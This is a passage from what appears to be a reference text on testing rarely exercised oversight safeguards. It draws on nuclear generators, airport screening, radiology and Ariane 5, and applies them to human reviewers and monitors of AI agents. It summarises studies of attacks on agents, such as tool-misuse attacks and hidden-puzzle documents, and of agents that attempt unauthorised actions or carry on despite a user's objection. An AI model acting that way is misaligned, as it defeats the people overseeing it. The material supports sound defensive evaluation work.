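Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes another kind of test in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, a team picks one recent decision that an AI system influenced and tries to reconstruct it from records within a set time, such as 72 hours. The resulting file must show what the system received and produced, which version was running, where the important inputs came from, and who was responsible for the review. An independent reviewer must be able to follow the file from beginning to end.

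This is a useful test of record-keeping, and a company can run it without waiting for an activation opportunity. It could reveal that team A didn't save the original emails, which would leave little evidence for a later fraud investigation. But it doesn't test intervention, because team A could pass by reconstructing any of its 60 approvals, even if its reviewer approves everything without reading it. The evaluator could learn more by choosing an inserted forgery as the case, since the file would then have to show when the request arrived, what the reviewer decided, and whether the old details stayed in force.

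### When a real demand can replace a scheduled test

Shutting down a plant for a test is expensive, so companies have asked whether a successful response to a real demand could replace the test. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, give a qualified yes for equipment that does both routine and safety work. Their example is part of a blowout preventer, which sits on an oil well. Drillers routinely use this part to hang off the drill pipe, but in an emergency it has to stop an uncontrolled flow.

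The mechanism's routine uses are non-critical demands, and a fault that appears in one can be repaired before an emergency. Jin and colleagues argue that such a demand can be about as valuable as a scheduled test if a thorough inspection follows. The inspection matters because a success may conceal a fault. For example, an alarm that needs two of three gas detectors to respond can sound even if the third has failed.

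Routine use also misses some faults. For example, hanging off a pipe doesn't reveal whether the closed preventer leaks. Jin and colleagues therefore keep the scheduled tests, at a lower frequency, to find these faults. They calculate the probability of failure by adding the contributions from both kinds of fault, as in the earlier example with 70% coverage. Full coverage would require testing under emergency conditions, such as releasing flammable gas to check a detector, which is undesirable.

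They give no credit for critical demands. A stopped fraud is evidence that team A's reviewer works, and it belongs in the count of successes. But a real fraud attempt comes too late to be a good way of finding faults. If a real forgery is the first sign that the reviewer misses forgeries, it could cost team A $250,000.

Routine updates can test part of a shutdown authority if engineers stop the agent for them with the same command and credentials they would use in an emergency. Someone should then check that every copy of the agent stopped. The updates don't test whether anyone notices an alert or dares to act on it, so those parts still need drills. Irregular updates also take longer to reveal faults. If updates come at random, once a month on average, a hidden fault lasts an average of a month before an update reveals it, compared with half a month if updates are exactly a month apart.

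### Whether tests predict real demands

American nuclear plants have emergency diesel generators that provide power if the normal supply fails. Regular tests typically make up more than 95% of the demands on them. In *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, Ma (2023) checked whether the resulting failure estimates also hold for real events by comparing them with unplanned demands at 95 plants from 2003 to 2022. Ma counted only events in which the plant's electrical supply had dropped and the generator had to take over, because other unplanned starts didn't require the generator to do its whole job.

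| What the generator had to do | Unplanned demands | Failures | Expected failures | 95% upper limit, relative to the industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 597 | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 times |
| Take up the load and run for the first hour | 347 | 1 | 1.1 | 4.1 times |
| Keep running after that | 5,346 hours | 4 | 6.3 | 1.5 times |

Ma concludes that the unplanned results are consistent with the industry estimates, which come from tests and real demands together. The last column, calculated from Ma's counts with the methods of the last section, shows that the data do not rule out generators failing to take up the load in real events at about four times the average rate. The result for long running is much stronger. Most evaluators of AI oversight can expect to have far less data than twenty years of records from 95 plants.

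An average can also hide large differences between machines. Over the whole study, four generators made by Worthington failed 38 times in tests and real demands, compared with the 12 failures expected from the industry average. A monitor's good test results at one company may likewise be weak evidence of how well a different monitor would work, or the same monitor with a different agent.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's earlier *Emergency Diesel Generator Executive Summary* describes different causes of failure in tests and unplanned demands, a difference that Ma's comparison doesn't cover. The summary reports 50 failures in 181 unplanned demands and 682 major tests between 1987 and 1993, but it combines the two groups, so their failure rates can't be compared directly. Failures in unplanned demands tended to involve instruments and controls, including switches that shut the generator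 down intermittently, and in about half of those cases staff never found the cause. The major tests mostly revealed electrical faults and leaking or loose parts. Many of the leaks appeared only after the generator had run for more than an hour, so the shorter monthly tests might have missed them. Similarly, if an AI agent's software restarts it after ten minutes, a drill that stops the agent for only five would miss the restart.

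About 70% of the generators' estimated unreliability came from maintenance in progress when an unplanned demand occurred. Of the 19 plants with a reliability target of 97.5%, 18 met it when NRC ignored maintenance, but none did when NRC included it. Scheduled tests are poor at revealing this problem because operators don't normally start a test while the generator is under maintenance. The newer data in Ma still show a substantial gap between the average share of time that generators are out of service for testing or maintenance (1.5%) and the chance that they fail to start (0.2%).

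Shutdown drills probably have the same bias if they always take place on a weekday morning, with the responsible engineer at their desk. An agent that runs day and night, all week, can cause trouble on a Sunday, when that engineer may be on a plane and nobody else has the password. The evaluator can reduce the bias by choosing drill times at random from all the hours when the agent runs and counting a drill as a failure if nobody is available to respond.

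## Testing human reviewers who rarely meet the event

A shutdown drill at a random hour tests whether somebody is available to respond. Team A's reviewer is always available, but may not notice a forged request after approving 60 genuine ones in a row. Success in a training session where half the examples are forgeries is little evidence that the reviewer would notice, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain what people are looking for.

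### How rarity affects detection

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which 12 observers looked for a tool among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. When tools were rare, they were also much quicker to decide correctly that a picture contained none, which suggests that they stopped searching sooner.

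Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar difference among specialists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

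The clinic and the study session differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since the radiologists had more reason to try hard when they believed the patients were real. The size of the gap matters more to an evaluator than its cause, because testing these radiologists only in the session would have produced a miss rate of 12%, when they missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic.

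How often each kind of target appears also affects whether reviewers spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees crude forgeries may therefore still be poor at spotting a rarer fraud, such as a request from a supplier's hijacked mailbox.

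The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies that found it in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and skin lesions. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Evans and colleagues describe people becoming less willing to call an ambiguous case a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

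Reading a change request is also different from scanning a picture, and a reviewer with a checklist may be less vulnerable. The evidence gives good reason to expect team A's reviewer to do worse in a quiet year than in training, but we can't tell from it how much worse.

### People who supervise AI agents

Recent studies of people checking an AI agent's work are closer to the reviewer's job. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, work with a silent defect, or a visible failure. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and others had the evidence and misread it.

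*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who reviewed the usual long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new interface a success.

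A record of real work is harder to interpret than a test in which the evaluator inserts the errors and so knows how many there are. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' known errors. These percentages are not hit rates, because the human may not have had a chance to catch the many errors that the agents caught themselves, and the total omits errors that nobody noticed.

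These studies cover different kinds of error and ways of displaying an agent's work, so they don't show how much rarity adds to the problem. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent. Their argument fits the evidence from visual search, but their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory didn't measure the effect.

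### Inserted threats at airports

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that weapons and bombs appear in well below 1% of bags screened at airports. Many airports therefore insert test events into everyday screening through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener detects it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

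*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one of the airport's screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, which deliberately included extra misses. After correction for those extra misses, 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. Some had a placement fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scenario no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images with a threat in a bag.

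Screeners might recognise such images as tests, so the 88% could be too high. But even if they caught all 34 of the unrealistic images in every hundred, they must also have caught 54 of the other 66, or 82%. Artificial appearance therefore can't account for most of the hits at this airport, although the realistic images may still have been easier to spot than a threat that an attacker had carefully hidden.

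A projected threat also exists only on the screen, so it doesn't test whether the officer who opens the bag finds anything. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. That figure is the top of a range and presumably comes from a different kind of test, but it is a reason not to treat the hit rate on projected images as the share of weapons that a checkpoint stops.

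### Running the test

The evaluator first chooses test cases that look like ordinary work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, found that undetected errors in its lower-autonomy incidents were most often in output that looked correct (114 of 152). In one case, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote an access check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw. For team A, a good test case is a polite email that quotes a real invoice number, not one full of spelling mistakes.

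The cases should also vary in kind and difficulty. Evans and colleagues included some mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before another screening detected the cancer. An evaluator can likewise include forgeries that fooled reviewers elsewhere. However, a set of only hard cases will give a lower hit rate than the usual mix of frauds, so the evaluator should decide the mix beforehand and record it. No set can cover every kind of fraud, because nobody can list all the methods fraudsters might use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about the ways a flexible agent might fail.

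Next, the evaluator disguises the test cases as real ones. Evans and colleagues gave theirs fictitious names, identification numbers and histories, and kept them out of the official records. They used each case only once in the clinic. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. Team A's reviewer can agree to tests on the same terms. Some tests should arrive late on a busy day, when the reviewer's attention is more likely to drift.

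Test cases should be as infrequent as is practical, but classroom tests usually make them very common. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, for example, 124 certified screeners judged 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. This gives a researcher many hits and misses quickly, but prohibited items are far rarer in a normal shift.

The evaluator then records at least the following:

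- **Hits:** the share of forged requests that the reviewer holds or rejects. The hold has to work, too. In the incident study, when an attempt to intervene failed in a lower-autonomy case, it was most often because the agent carried on or escalated although the user objected (25 of 42).
- **False alarms:** the share of genuine requests that the reviewer holds or rejects.
- **Time to act:** how long the reviewer takes to respond to a forgery, compared with the limit in the activation condition.

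Time spent on genuine requests is an unreliable warning sign. Wolfe and colleagues' observers became quicker to answer "no" as tools became rare, but in an eye-tracking experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), detection improved without any significant change in the time people took to answer "no".

An inserted forgery tests only error detection. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this from two other things human oversight may have to do, which are taking over when a system fails and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. To test a takeover, the evaluator could stop team A's agent halfway through a batch of invoices and see whether staff pay the rest correctly without paying any invoice twice. To test the combination, the evaluator would have to compare the joint results of the agent and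 reviewer with the results of each alone, including genuine changes that the reviewer wrongly blocked.

### Team A's 40 forged requests

In the year after the quiet one, team A's evaluator inserts 40 fraudulent change requests among the genuine ones. The reviewer holds or rejects 34 and approves six, a hit rate of 85%. The 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, runs from about 71% to 93%, so the results are compatible with a reviewer who misses anywhere from about 7% to 29% of fraudulent requests.

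| | 60 genuine changes in the quiet year | 40 inserted forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | Approve | Hold or reject |
| Team A's reviewer | 60 of 60 correct | 34 of 40 correct |
| Someone who approves everything | 60 of 60 correct | 0 of 40 correct |
| Someone who rejects everything | 0 of 60 correct | 40 of 40 correct |
| What the result tests | Whether the reviewer follows the procedure and lets genuine changes through | Whether the reviewer detects forgeries |

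The evaluator can combine the two columns into a single measure of skill, such as the d′ from the start of this reference, only if the false-alarm rate comes from the same period as the hit rate. The reviewer may have become warier during the test year and started holding genuine changes as well, so the evaluator should also count how many of that year's genuine changes the reviewer holds.

An overall hit rate can hide a weakness against one kind of fraud. Suppose the evaluator used five forgeries for each of the eight combinations described earlier, which varied the mailbox, the presence of inside help and the size of the supplier. If all six misses involved a hijacked mailbox, the reviewer would have caught only 14 of the 20 forgeries that used one, and the overall rate of 85% could overstate how many the reviewer would catch if fraudsters switched to hijacked mailboxes. Even if the reviewer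 caught all five forgeries for one combination, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for that combination would be 45%.

The evaluator should also find out why the reviewer missed each forgery that got through. Gaube and colleagues' preconditions, set out earlier, help sort the misses. If the screen didn't show the old account number, the reviewer lacked information, and more training wouldn't help. If the reviewer saw the change of account and thought it normal, training might help. If the reviewer had doubts but approved the request because a manager wanted the invoice paid that day, the problem lies with the reviewer's authority or the manager's targets. The reviewer's own explanation isn't enough to tell these cases apart. *Looks Fine to Me* compared what people believed about their oversight with what they did and achieved, and showed how confident they were. An evaluator can do something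 similar by checking which records the reviewer opened before approving each forgery.

### The effect of the test on the reviewer

An obvious objection to this test is that inserting cases makes the event less rare. If rarity makes reviewers miss the event, the insertions will improve the performance that the evaluator is trying to measure.

At team A the objection is serious. If 60 genuine changes also arrive in the test year, 40 of the 100 requests are forgeries. To keep those 40 to 1% of requests, as in the hospital, the evaluator would need 3,960 genuine requests, which would take 66 years to arrive. Harmless test requests could dilute the forgeries, but reducing them even to 10% would take another 300 requests and give the reviewer nearly seven times the usual work. Evans and colleagues had a large flow of real cases and 14 radiologists, each of whom saw about eight inserted cases. They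 analysed the whole practice as if it were one observer. A company with many reviewers could do the same, but it would learn about the group and very little about any one reviewer.

Becker and colleagues give some idea of how inserted cases change performance. Students searched for particular letters on a screen, and the researchers added "probe" trials, which always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In the eye-tracking experiment, the probes raised overall prevalence from about 20% to 40%, and the hit rate on the other trials rose from 68% to 76%. In another experiment, participants looked for two different letters, and for some of them every probe contained the same letter. They got better at detecting that letter but not the other one. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

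We can't use a search for letters to work out how many percentage points to subtract from team A's 85%, but it supports treating that figure as optimistic for a year without tests. The misses are more informative than the hits, because a reviewer who misses 15% of forgeries when 40% of requests are forged is unlikely to do better when almost none are, unless the test cases were harder than real ones.

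The order of the results is also useful, because the reviewer meets the first few forgeries after a long run of genuine requests, before the test has made fraud seem common. If four of the six misses came among the first ten forgeries, the hit rate would be 60% for those ten and 93% for the other 30. The early rate would be a better estimate of a real fraudster's chance of being caught after a quiet year, although with only ten cases it would be very uncertain. The evaluator can keep later forgeries from becoming too easy to catch by not telling the reviewer after each hit that it was a test, provided someone else takes over the held requests before the reviewer contacts a supplier or the police.

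Another option is to insert forgeries permanently, as airports do with threat images. Any improvement then becomes part of the safeguard, and the hit rate reflects the conditions in which the reviewer will keep working. The improvement may also last after a short run of tests ends. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners became better at spotting banned objects when many appeared, and stayed better when the objects became rare again.

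Permanent testing has drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets with feedback also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their participants rarely raised false alarms anyway. At team A, more false alarms would mean more calls to suppliers and some late payments. The evaluator would also have to keep changing the kinds of forgery, since practice with one kind may not help with another. If team A later stopped the tests to save money, it could no longer assume that the reviewer would catch 85% of even the familiar kinds.

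## Deciding whether the mechanism can be left out

The 40 forged requests gave team A a good idea of how well its reviewer works, but didn't show whether the team needs one. Suppose the reviewer's salary is $60,000 a year. The manager who wanted to save that money can reasonably ask what the company gets for it, and might propose removing the reviewer for a year to see whether losses rise.

### Removing a mechanism to see what changes

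A removal trial, which AI researchers call an ablation, compares how a system does with and without a mechanism. If more goes wrong without the mechanism, the difference is an estimate of what it prevents. But the trial is informative only if events that meet the activation condition reach the point where the mechanism would act. Team B has already gone a year without a reviewer, and nobody learned anything about reviewers because no fraudulent request arrived.

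An evaluator who removes a mechanism to test whether it is needed can choose test events that require it, which avoids another year without any such event. Sohail and Haider (2026) planned such a trial in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, for business software in which a language model creates client records, invoices and notes on a user's behalf. They can switch off three safeguards separately, and each safeguard has its own test requests.

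| Safeguard to switch off | What it does | Requests that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission filter | Hides actions the user isn't allowed to take | A user with restricted rights asks to delete a client |
| Validation | Rejects incomplete requests before anything happens | A user asks to create a client but gives only a name |
| Confirmation | Holds work with several steps until the user approves it | A user asks for a new client and then an invoice |

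This design is right, but Sohail and Haider left the study for later. They ran 25 requests twice, once with all three safeguards on and once with all three off. With the safeguards, the system completed 23 tasks and did no harm. Without them, it completed 17 and changed the wrong client's records twice.

They hypothesised that disabling a safeguard increases the kind of unsafe action it targets. They still count this as confirmed, but a trial that disables three safeguards together can't show it. The results for the permission filter are even evidence against the hypothesis. With the filter off, the model attempted three unauthorised actions, and the application's own permission checks rejected them all.

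The two wrong changes are better evidence that something in the group matters. The application accepted them because the user was allowed to make the change and the data were in the right format. Both came from four requests with ambiguous names, such as one to update John's phone number when there were three Johns. None of the four caused harm with the safeguards on. However, even if the safeguards made no difference, two harmful results among these eight trials would both occur in the four trials without safeguards about 21% of the time.

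The lower completion rate shows why it is useful to measure more than harm. When a user left out a client's email address, the validation step listed the missing fields, and the model asked for them. Without validation, the model received a vague error and needed three rounds instead of one.

### A test with nothing to prevent

Even a test full of attacks may contain almost nothing for a safeguard to prevent. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested a set of safeguards for AI agents on six benchmarks (standard collections of test cases). One of them, Agent Security Bench, contains attacks that try to make an agent run a malicious tool. With the model GPT-5.6-Terra, 44.6% of these attacks succeeded without safeguards and 13.2% succeeded with them.

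On another benchmark, OmniLeak, in which attackers try to make a group of agents leak database records, the same model scored 0.1% without any safeguards. The two percentages measure different things, since the OmniLeak score averages how much information each attack exposed. Kachuee and colleagues also had to reconstruct the benchmark because the original code and data weren't available. Still, a score of 0.1% leaves almost no room for improvement. Someone who ran only OmniLeak would find that the safeguards prevented almost no leakage, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 65.2% to 61.6%. That drop is within the margin of error, but it could still persuade a company to switch the safeguards off.

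The company would regret this if it later changed models. Without the safeguards, Grok-4.3 scored 16.3% on OmniLeak, and the safeguards reduced this to 0.1%. On a third benchmark, OverThink, GPT-5.6-Terra was the more vulnerable model. OverThink hides a puzzle in a document to make the model waste computation, which worked on GPT-5.6-Terra in 34.5% of cases and never on Grok-4.3. The result of a removal trial therefore applies only to the agent tested, and a company that changes its agent needs to run the trial again.

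Kachuee and colleagues also tested parts of their system separately. One part consists of fixed rules about which agents may send each other messages, in what format, and with what capabilities. Across all six benchmarks, removing these rules from the full system raised the overall attack success rate from 4.8% to 5.1%, a difference within the margin of error. This does not show that the rules are useless, because many of the attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools, and so never broke a rule. Two of the benchmarks also involved only a single agent, so rules about messages between agents were of little use there. In one case where an attack did break a rule, by sending a prohibited web address, the rules blocked it.

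The benefit of another safeguard depends on how users respond to it, and the trial included no users. When the safeguard flagged an action as possibly unwanted, it asked for confirmation, and the system withheld the action because nobody answered. In practice some users would click "approve", so the safeguard would prevent less than it did in the trial.

A mechanism may also seem to have little effect because the test consists mostly of ordinary work. GuardAD, a safeguard for AI models that drive cars, checks the model's proposed action against rules about the surrounding traffic and prompts the model to reconsider if the action breaks one. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested it with three driving models in *GUARDAD* and had two other AI models grade the answers.

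| | Accident-prone scenes | Common driving |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in task score, first grader | 6.85 points | 3.00 points |
| Gain in task score, second grader | 23.13 points | 3.07 points |
| Change in accident rate, first grader | Down 32.07 points, from 68.76% | Not measured |

An evaluator who tested GuardAD only in common driving scenes would see a gain of three points and might doubt that it was worth the extra computing time. Those scenes couldn't show the main benefit, a reduction in accidents, because Zhang and colleagues measured accidents only in accident-prone scenes.

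The larger figures can mislead in the other direction. A reduction of 32 points in scenes chosen because they lead to accidents is not the reduction a driver would see in a year on the road. To estimate the yearly benefit, an evaluator multiplies three numbers:

yearly benefit = events per year × reduction in the chance of harm per event × cost of the harm

A removal trial can supply the reduction per event, but the number of events per year has to come from the operating record or other companies' experience.

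### When two safeguards cover for each other

Removal trials have another weakness, even when many events reach the mechanism. Suppose an automated monitor checks every action an agent proposes, and a human approver checks whatever the monitor lets through. Each misses 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent.

| Safeguards in place | Chance that a harmful action gets through | Chance that ten harmful actions all fail |
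|---|---|---|
| Monitor and approver | 1% | 90% |
| Monitor only | 10% | 35% |
| Approver only | 10% | 35% |
| Neither | 100% | 0% |

Removing the approver makes a harmful action ten times as likely to get through. Yet if the monitor alone misses 10% of harmful actions, a trial with ten such actions has a 35% chance of ending without harm, and the company may well then decide that the approver was redundant. To rule out a 10% miss rate at 95% confidence, the evaluator would need to see the monitor stop 29 harmful actions in a row.

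If the company then puts the approver back and removes the monitor, this second trial also has a 35% chance of ending without harm. About 12% of the time, both trials end without harm and seem to show that the company needs neither safeguard. If it then removes both, every harmful action gets through.

Running more events doesn't solve this problem. If the monitor and the approver each caught everything, removing either one would never cause harm, even in a trial with a million events. Each trial would correctly show that the company could do without one safeguard as long as it kept the other, but the two results together wouldn't show that it could do without both. Once the company removes one safeguard, the earlier trial of removing the other no longer applies, because the first safeguard was still in place during that trial.

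Removing Sohail and Haider's permission filter caused no unauthorised action because the application made its own permission checks. A trial that removed those checks and kept the filter might also find no unauthorised action, so either safeguard could seem unnecessary while the other was in place. The Therac-25's designers relied on software that had seemed safe on an older machine because hardware interlocks had kept its faults from causing harm.

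If there are only a few safeguards, an evaluator can try every combination. Kachuee and colleagues did this with three groups of safeguards, which took eight runs. An evaluator can also record what each safeguard would have done about the same events. In normal operation, the approver never sees the events the monitor stops, so nobody knows whether the approver would have caught them too. Kachuee and colleagues' system has a "shadow mode" that records a safeguard's decision and lets the event continue. If the test events can't do any damage, an evaluator can use such a mode to follow each one through the whole system.

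Suppose team A's evaluator had done this with the 40 forged requests, letting each continue to a small payment regardless of the reviewer's decision. The reviewer caught 34. The bank's name check stopped 30 of the payments. What the reviewer adds depends on which ten the bank missed:

- If the reviewer caught all ten, the two together stopped every forgery. Without the reviewer, ten would have got through.
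- If the ten include the six that the reviewer missed, those six got through anyway. Without the reviewer, only four more would have done so.

The reviewer's hit rate is 85% and the bank's is 75% in both situations, so team A can't use the two rates alone to work out what the reviewer adds. It needs to compare the results case by case.

### Good reasons to leave a mechanism out

There are good reasons to leave out a mechanism, but a year without events is not one of them. The evaluator should first ask whether the event that would require the mechanism can occur at all, for the same reason that the crisis planners asked whether a capability was applicable before asking whether it was necessary.

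An oversight mechanism is unnecessary if the event that would require it can't occur. Suppose team A changed its software so that nobody could edit a supplier's bank details, and a supplier with a new account had to register again. A forged change request would then have no effect. The evidence for this is the software's design, which an evaluator can test by trying to get around it. The evaluator should also consider other ways to commit the fraud. A fraudster might register as the supplier instead, and team A would then need someone to check registrations.

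The event may be possible but do so little harm that nobody needs to stop it. If the agent could pay no more than $200 to a new account until the supplier had confirmed receiving the money, each fraud would cost at most $200. Three frauds a year, the upper bound from team A's quiet year, would cost at most $600. The total also has to be limited, because an attacker who can automate a $200 fraud may repeat it thousands of times.

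Team A could also leave out the reviewer if another mechanism, such as the bank's name check, stopped the same frauds. To establish this, the evaluator has to test that mechanism without the reviewer, on the kinds of forgery the reviewer now catches. The company should then record that it depends on that mechanism. Otherwise, somebody at the bank might drop the name check, thinking that its customers all have reviewers.

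A good argument for leaving a gap would include facts about the agents in it, for instance that they had no access to the internet or to anything valuable. The gap's small size is not enough on its own, because a small share of traffic can carry a large share of the risk. The traffic that OpenAI's monitor left out was less than 0.1% of the total but could have carried far more than 0.1% of the risk.

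Finally, the mechanism may cost more than it saves. The manager makes this argument about the reviewer, and it's legitimate if team A knows enough about the risk.

### Whether anything could ever be removed

Someone might object that these standards would make it impossible to remove any safeguard. Nearly every safeguard against rare events has an empty record. If an empty record never counts against a safeguard, companies will add a new one after each incident and keep them all.

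An empty record doesn't count for or against a safeguard. The company still has to decide whether to leave it out, and can use costs, test results and other companies' experience.

For team A, the decision depends on how often the fraud would have to occur for the reviewer to be worth the money. Each fraud costs $250,000, and the reviewer catches 85% of them. Suppose for now that nothing else would stop them. The reviewer then saves an average of $212,500 per attempted fraud, and the break-even rate is

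60,000 / (0.85 × 250,000) = 0.28 frauds a year

This is about one fraud every three and a half years. If frauds are more frequent, the reviewer is worth the cost on average.

Before abolishing the reviewer because of a clean record, the manager would want evidence that the rate of fraudulent requests is below the break-even rate of 0.28 a year. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3/0.28, or about 10.6 years without a fraudulent request at team B's volume of 20,000 payments a year, assuming the evaluator would have discovered every fraud. If the evaluator would have discovered only half, it takes about 21 years. One year without a fraudulent request is very weak evidence, because about 75% of years would have none even if the rate were exactly at break-even.

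The 85% hit rate is uncertain too. At 71%, the low end of the interval given earlier, the break-even rate is 0.34 frauds a year and the wait is 8.9 years. At 93%, the high end, the break-even rate is 0.26 frauds a year and the wait is 11.6 years. So estimating the hit rate more precisely wouldn't help much.

Ten years is too long to wait, and fraudsters would have changed their methods by then. It would be faster to combine the records of similar companies, since eleven with team B's volume would provide the same exposure in a year. The companies would need to face the same kind of fraud, and their records would be less independent if a single gang attacked several of them. An insurer may already have such figures. If companies like team A's turned out to face this fraud once in 20 years, the reviewer would save about $10,600 a year on average and cost $60,000, which would give the manager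 a good case for leaving the reviewer out.

Testing the other safeguards could help even more, because the calculation so far assumes that a fraud succeeds whenever the reviewer misses it or isn't there. If the bank's name check stops 30 of 40 forgeries, as in the example above, the reviewer makes a difference only to the 10 it misses.

| What else could stop the fraud | Share of frauds that only the reviewer stops | Break-even rate | Fraud-free years needed |
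|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 0.28 a year | 10.6 |
| A bank check whose ten misses the reviewer all catches | 25% | 0.96 a year | 3.1 |
| A bank check whose ten misses include the reviewer's six | 10% | 2.4 a year | 1.2 |

In the last row, the quiet year team A already has is almost enough. The two shares come from only ten and four forgeries, so team A should test more before relying on them. But a few weeks of testing could replace most of a decade of waiting.

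The manager should also consider a cheaper reviewer. Team A pays $60,000 for 60 reviews a year, or $1,000 per review. If a clerk could do the same checks for $100 each, the yearly cost would fall to $6,000 and the break-even rate to one fraud in about 35 years. Many arguments about abolishing a safeguard are probably better settled by making it cheaper, since a cheap safeguard needs to prevent very little loss to justify its cost.

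The objection is partly right about the burden of proof. If team A needs 95% confidence to abolish its reviewer, while team B could hire one without evidence, safeguards will accumulate. For a loss the company can absorb, both teams could compare their best estimate of the fraud rate with 0.28. A stricter standard for removal makes more sense when a single failure would be disastrous or irreversible, because the average loss then matters less than the chance of even one failure.

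### The protection that Ariane 5 left out

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the engineers' decision to leave a safeguard out of the guidance software.

The software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, had to convert some large-format numbers into 16-bit integers, which can't go above 32,767. If a number was too big, the conversion failed and the guidance computer shut down. An analysis had found seven variables with this risk. The engineers protected four but left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

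One of the three unprotected numbers depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. On Ariane 4, that number couldn't reach its limit while this software was running in flight. Ariane 4's flights therefore contained no activation opportunity for the missing protection, and their record couldn't show whether a rocket with a different path would need it. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the number exceeded its limit and the backup computer shut down. The active computer, which had the same software, shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later.

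The engineers had appealed to two of the good reasons described above, that the event couldn't occur and that protecting against it had a drawback. Neither reason was foolish, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used data on the rocket's path to check how the unprotected variables would behave. The project's partners had even agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the guidance unit's requirements. The engineers could have created the event in a ground test with simulated signals, which would have exposed the fault for much less than the cost of a rocket.

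The accident also shows why keeping everything isn't a safe policy. The failed conversion belonged to a function that had no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, the function kept running into the flight so that the countdown could restart quickly after a late hold, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the function. According to the Board, the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because it seemed unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Board recommended that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed.

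Ariane 4's good record was therefore a poor reason to leave out the protection or to keep the function. Both decisions required someone to work out what would happen on Ariane 5's flight path.

The response to the failed conversion was also part of the problem. The system detected the error, and its specification then required the computer to shut down. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, when a healthy backup can take over, but not for a software fault that both computers share. The Board suggested that the computers could have continued to send their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. An evaluator considering restoring a missing safeguard should check both whether it would detect the event and what it would do in response.

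### Hydrogen in nuclear plants

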